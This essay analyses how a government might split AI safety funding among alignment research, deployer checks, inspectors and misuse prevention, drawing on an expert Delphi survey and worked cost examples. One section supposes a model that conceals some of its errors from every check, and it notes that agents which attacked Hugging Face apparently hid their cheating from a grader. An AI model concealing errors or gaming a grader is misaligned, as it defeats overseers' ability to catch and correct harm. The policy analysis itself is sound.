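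With £5 million to spend, the government should put £1 million into inspectors, £1 million into misuse prevention and £3 million into alignment research. In the table, these are the five separate millions that prevent the most harm, £30 million in total. Alignment research gets the most money even though its first million prevents less harm than the first million spent on inspectors.

A roughly right split does nearly as well as the best one. If the government gave £1 million to each of the four measures and the fifth million to alignment research, it would prevent £28.5 million of harm, only 5% less than with the best split. Putting all £5 million into alignment research would prevent only £20 million, assuming the fourth and fifth millions prevented £3 million and £2 million. A government that doesn't trust its estimates therefore has a good reason to spread its money. The exception is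 a measure that achieves nothing until it reaches a certain size. For example, Colorado's attorney general, with two days of staff time a week, probably can't run even one serious investigation of a large lender.

The rule applies to each resource separately. A law that makes hospitals test their AI tools takes up parliamentary time that other bills could use and inspectors that other regulators could hire, but it takes little from a research fund. Any estimate of the harm a measure prevents also has to account for how everyone else responds, including any cut in safety spending by developers who expect deployers to do more.

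### When one measure depends on another

The figures in the table assume that each measure works equally well whatever happens to the others, which is often false. For example, suppose a model makes an error in 2% of tasks and the deployer's checks miss 10% of those errors. In 1,000 tasks, the model makes 20 errors and two get through. Halving either the model's error rate or the deployer's miss rate would cut that to one. If both improvements cost the same, it doesn't matter which one the government pays for.

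Now suppose the model conceals a quarter of its errors so well that no check finds them. Five of the 20 errors get through whatever the deployer does. The deployer also misses an average of 1.5 of the other 15, so 6.5 tasks go wrong on average.

| Change | Concealed errors | Visible errors the deployer misses | Total per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| Deployer halves its miss rate | 5 | 0.75 | 5.75 |
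| Model makes half as many errors | 2.5 | 0.75 | 3.25 |
| Model conceals half as large a share | 2.5 | 1.75 | 4.25 |

Improving the model now prevents more than four times as much harm as improving the deployer's checks. Even research that only makes more errors visible, without reducing their number, does three times as much good as improving the checks.

But making errors visible helps only if deployers check for them. If the deployer missed 90% of visible errors instead of 10%, 18.5 tasks would go wrong, and halving the concealed share would prevent only 0.25 of them, compared with 2.25 under the careful deployer. A government that funds interpretability research but neglects hospitals' checking procedures could lose most of the benefit.

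How much a model conceals depends on the product. When a notes tool records the wrong drug, a doctor can see the mistake, and there is little reason to think the tool is hiding others. Agents are more worrying, since the ones that attacked Hugging Face were apparently trying to hide their cheating from a grader. The case for spending on alignment research rather than on deployers' checks is therefore stronger for agents than for tools that draft text for a person to read.

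A second check may also add less than it seems to. McDermid and colleagues note that safety engineers look for common-mode failures, in which several systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they share a software design. They suggest using this idea to judge the safeguards on AI models. In the original case, without concealment, a second check that also missed 10% of errors would reduce the total from two to 0.2, provided its misses were unrelated to those of the first. If the second check were another copy of the hospital's model, it might miss the same errors, leaving the total at two.

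### What 272 experts expect

Real estimates would be more useful than invented ones. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists about 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and can then revise their answers. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 specialists completed all three.

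For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to express how likely each level was by 2030. A catastrophic outcome could be more than a million deaths, a loss of over $100 billion, or something comparable such as a global collapse of democracy. The experts did this twice, once assuming that companies and governments carried on as usual and once assuming that they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the average probability of a catastrophic outcome for some of the risks.

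| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Models with dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition that leads developers to cut corners | 17% | 7% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic measures, only five remained above 10%, though none fell below 5%. Environmental harm was one of the five, at 12%, so ranking risks by their remaining chance of catastrophe would put it level with weapons and cyberattacks. A funder who wanted to know where effort made the most difference would look first at dangerous capabilities and competition between developers, which each fell by ten percentage points.

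The marginal rule favours the second approach, but the study gives little further help in applying it. Saeri and colleagues did not ask what the measures would cost, and without costs nobody can turn the percentages into harm prevented per pound. They also described the measures so briefly that experts may have imagined quite different policies, and they warn that the larger risks may have fallen further partly because they started higher. *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, a set of slides by Thompson, one of the study's authors, lists the feasibility and cost of particular measures as questions still to study.

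The 24 risks don't fit neatly into the four emphases either. Weapons and cyberattacks belong to misuse, but the study's definition of dangerous capabilities covers misuse, misalignment and accidents. Overreliance, the main target of user education, ranked 20th in severity but eighth when all the experts named their top three concerns, which could include risks outside their own field. No risk was a top-three concern for more than 27% of the panel.

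### How far to trust the percentages

There are good reasons to think the percentages are too high. Experts rated only the risks they specialised in, and people tend to specialise in what worries them. Some experts had also nominated themselves to take part. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which subject experts gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the risks this way, because they overlap and the experts never estimated the combined chance.

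The word "catastrophic" also covers outcomes of very different sizes. American regulators have typically valued preventing one death at around $10 million or more, so a million deaths would count as a loss of at least $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Two risks with the same percentage could therefore deserve very different amounts of money.

One panellist raised a more basic problem, using the example of a formula doctors use to estimate kidney function. The panellist wrote that some versions give estimates that are too high for certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. The problem is whether a funder should count all the resulting deaths as harm from the formula, or only those beyond the number that would have occurred with the likely alternative, perhaps an expensive blood test that insurers would not cover. The marginal rule requires the second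 figure, but the panel's instructions evidently left some experts unsure which one to give.

On the other hand, the survey finished before the break-ins of summer 2026. One panellist doubted that AI tools were yet advanced enough to create their own goals, and others thought misalignment implausible with current designs. Some of these panellists might answer differently now. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, another of the study's authors, said the findings are what experts think is "worth paying attention to now", and that the researchers do not claim these things will definitely happen.

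### What a responsibility rating can say about spending

The experts also rated how responsible each party was for dealing with each risk, on a scale of one to five. Developers of general-purpose models got a median of four or five for nearly every risk, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies for most risks. Deployers were rated moderately to highly responsible for many risks. Affected people, who are among the most exposed to harm, usually got a median of two or three. Saeri and colleagues describe users' responsibility inconsistently, as moderate at most in one passage and moderate to high in another.

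These ratings don't justify spending more on models than on hospitals or banks, though supporters of alignment research could read them that way. Thompson's slides show that the rating combined three questions: whether a party should deal with the risk, whether it can, and whether its choices cause or reduce the harm. None of these questions is about whether public money would help. A factory may be entirely responsible for its smoke, but most governments respond by requiring a filter and hiring someone to check it, not by giving the factory a grant.

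The high ratings for developers are therefore better evidence for making developers pay, and the high ratings for governments are evidence for hiring regulators. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's own summary, calls for enforceable rules, international coordination and stronger measures against the largest risks, but it doesn't recommend how to divide money between research and deployer rules. Regulating deployers may still be good value despite their moderate rating. For example, an inspector who persuades a hospital to compare AI notes with prescriptions may prevent a lot of harm cheaply.

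Comparing responsibility with vulnerability is a better guide to spending. Thompson's slides label the combination of high responsibility and low vulnerability "Underinvestment?" A party that could prevent harm but suffers little from it has a weak reason to act, so public pressure or money is more likely to change what happens. The panel rated developers moderately to highly vulnerable, mainly through lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations, and rated users and the public highly to extremely vulnerable. Developers are therefore less exposed than users and the public, but they still have some reason to prevent harm.

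The panel's members came from 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were in Europe or North America. Of the 227 who gave a type of employer, 156 worked at universities or other research organisations, 12 in government and nine at leading AI companies. The published breakdown has no separate category for hospitals, banks or other deployers. Few panellists are likely to have run a public budget or a hospital ward, and people who have might hold different views on what deployers can do.

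Commonwealth Bank of Australia, itself a deployer, funded the study and reviewed its design. Banks have an obvious interest in a finding that developers bear more responsibility than they do. Saeri and colleagues say that the bank did not influence the data, analysis or reporting, and nothing in the results suggests otherwise.

Some of the panel's disagreements were more about values than facts. One expert argued that users should bear more responsibility than developers for discrimination, because punishing knife-makers for stabbings would only lead them to make blunt knives. Another compared developers to social media platforms, which can do more about false information than the individuals who share it. Saeri and colleagues think such differences are largely about who should be responsible, so a larger panel would not resolve them.

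### Research now and rules later

Saeri and colleagues argue that deployers and users could not prevent the worst harms because they would act too late or too locally. The survey did not ask about timing, so this is their interpretation. The underlying argument is that researchers need years to develop a method, while a legislature can write rules for deployers after seeing how they fail. If so, a government should fund research early and hold off on deployer rules until they are needed.

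Waiting is often reasonable. Suppose a rule would cost companies £40 million, and there is a 10% chance that the harm it is meant to prevent will occur. If the government acts now, companies pay the £40 million whether or not the harm would have occurred. If it waits and the harm occurs, people lose £200 million before the rule takes effect, and companies then pay the £40 million. The average cost of waiting is 10% of £240 million, or £24 million, so waiting is cheaper.

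The answer changes when the first harm is very large and irreversible. If that harm would cost £2 billion, the average cost of waiting rises to £204 million, about five times the cost of acting now. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, generally favours giving deployers the final say but accepts that people worried about irreversible mistakes have good reason to look to developers. A developer can hold back a dangerous model before it spreads, for example by not publishing its weights, while its customers might not detect the danger in time.

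Recent experience does not fit the first half of the timing argument well. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the main duties on deployers of high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. By contrast, Anthropic's automated researchers reduced well-defined failures in small models within 48 hours, though nobody knows how long it will take to make a far more capable agent reliable. A government that plans to regulate deployers after an accident should therefore allow for several years of delay, which makes waiting riskier than it looks. It could shorten the delay by drafting the rule and training inspectors in advance.

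The falling cost of automated research also complicates the advice to start early. If agents will soon do an experiment for a small fraction of what a researcher charges today, a funder may get more for its money by waiting a year. That doesn't hold for work the agents depend on, such as good tests, or for training people who can judge the results, and a government would regret postponing these parts of alignment research most.

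Irreversible harm can come from routine automated decisions as well as extreme scenarios. Robodebt's victims got money back, but refunds could not undo the deaths connected with the debts. A legislature deciding which deployer rules can wait should therefore ask whether an apology and a payment would make up for the harm. They would for a cancelled gym class or an overpriced ticket, but they might not for a wrong prescription or a stopped benefit, so rules for uses like prescribing and benefits should come before the first scandal.

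### Whether extreme risks crowd out present harms

All this assumes that a government can weigh extreme and everyday harms on the same scale. AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, doubts that governments do this in practice. Müller and Spielkamp argue in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that talk of superintelligence draws money and attention away from harm people suffer now. They criticize longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future should dominate our decisions, but they don't dismiss long-term risks.

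Müller and Spielkamp object mainly to the expected-value arithmetic. If a policy has even a 1% chance of saving a practically endless line of future generations, its expected benefit exceeds that of anything that helps only people alive today. A hospital, a fair welfare system and a person's right not to be discriminated against all become negligible by comparison. They accept that work on present harms and work on future harms could inform each other, but say this becomes impossible once one side's method guarantees that side always wins.

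This is a good objection to letting expected values over endless generations set a public budget, but a much weaker one to spending on extreme risks, because the case for that spending doesn't depend on future generations. The Delphi panel looked only as far as 2030 and expected pragmatic measures to cut the chance of a misalignment catastrophe by eight percentage points. At the minimum loss of $100 billion, that cut is worth $8 billion. A grant programme that achieved a hundredth of that reduction would be worth $80 million, about twice the size of Britain's Alignment Project.

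Müller and Spielkamp would not accept the eight points. They distrust probabilities obtained by polling experts about unprecedented events, and Saeri and colleagues describe their own figures as beliefs, not real-world frequencies. If the panel overestimated the reduction tenfold, the same programme would be worth $8 million on this calculation, less than it costs. Assuming a million deaths would make it worth far more. The estimate is too uncertain to set a budget, but it shifts the disagreement from the value of unborn generations to the size of a risk in the next few years, which evidence can help estimate.

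Some experimental evidence suggests that attention to extreme AI risks does not displace concern about present ones. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in PNAS in 2025. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe in any case.

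These experiments are strong evidence against the claim that warnings of extinction distract the public. They are much weaker evidence about governments, because a person can worry about two things at once, but governments have to divide limited time and money between issues. Müller and Spielkamp are mostly concerned with influence over those government decisions. They report that a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and that Heinrich then became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. This shows that people worried about extreme risks had access to an important office, but not which issues Heinrich would otherwise have pursued.

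The main recent retreats from protecting people against present harms were Colorado's decision to weaken its AI law and the EU's delay to its deployer duties. Concern about superintelligence played no obvious part in either. Companies' complaints about compliance costs are probably a bigger obstacle to stronger rules on hiring software or credit scoring than alignment researchers are.

The trade-off also depends on whether the money is private or public. A donor who gives to alignment research out of fear of extinction might otherwise have given to pandemic prevention, or to nothing, so the gift may not reduce funding for anti-discrimination groups. A public research council with a fixed AI budget does face the trade-off. It could address Müller and Spielkamp's worry by setting separate budgets for present and future harms and applying the marginal rule within each. That would sacrifice some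 efficiency, but it would keep the council from committing all the money on the basis of one speculative number.

Müller and Spielkamp also argue that violations of rights can weaken democracy, and that a weakened democracy may be unable to cooperate with others against a severe threat. They admit that how often this happens needs more research. But if they are right, holding deployers accountable helps reduce extinction risk, a benefit funders usually expect from alignment research. Even funders who care only about extinction would then undervalue deployer accountability if they left this benefit out of their calculations.

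### Layers of responsibility

Most writers who have considered the whole supply chain recommend some combination of the four approaches, though they disagree about who should have final authority. Saeri and colleagues would keep primary responsibility with developers and governments and use everyone else as additional layers of defence. They worry that if many parties share responsibility, none may take it. They also warn that the two main layers could weaken together, because developers under competitive pressure may lobby governments for looser rules.

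Wang divides authority by type of decision. Developers, subject to outside testing, would decide whether a powerful model is safe enough to release. The deployer, which knows the contracts and local rules and will answer for the result, would decide whether an agent may take a particular action, such as sending data to another company or changing a customer's account. Wang compares official frameworks from the EU, the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada and finds that all spread responsibility along the AI supply chain, with the EU placing the most on developers.

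Wang's division is sensible for a bank that buys an agent from another company, and it implies spending on both testers for models and trained staff and good records at deployers. Wang gives the deployer authority because it bears the consequences, but strangers often bear them too, as the gym customer in Melbourne did. The division is also harder to apply when a developer uses its own model internally, because the same company then controls both levels. Before the Hugging Face attack, for example, there was no separate deployer to restrain the developer. For internal deployment, someone outside the company needs to take on that role.

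Layers also have to differ enough that they don't all fail at once. If developers, deployers and regulators all rely on the developer's own test results, one bad test makes every layer fail. A government with money for one more layer would usually do better to pay for an independent test than for another official to read the same results.

Where safety specialists should work depends partly on what they need to see. McDermid and colleagues, who are safety engineers, describe how hard it is to assess an electric motor without knowing which car it will go into. It might drive one wheel or a whole axle, and considering every possibility is harder than analysing one real design. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor, which favours putting specialists in deployers such as hospitals, banks and shipping companies. But specialists also need to see the design, which deployers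 seldom can. In established industries such as aerospace, the manufacturer does much of the analysis and independent experts check it, with more independence where more harm is possible.

McDermid and colleagues want to connect the two kinds of work, so that what a developer learns about a model's weaknesses reaches, for example, the engineer using it to plan a ship's voyage. Few people currently have that job. Suppose a health ministry can hire ten specialists for 1,000 hospitals. If it spreads them evenly, each covers 100 hospitals and can spend about two days a year at each. If it puts all ten inside a developer, they may find hidden faults but will never see a doctor sign a note without reading it. A single team at the health service could instead turn the developer's findings into a test with planted errors and send it to every hospital to run on its own staff. The developer could also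 learn from the results which errors doctors fail to catch, and those are the ones most worth removing from the model.
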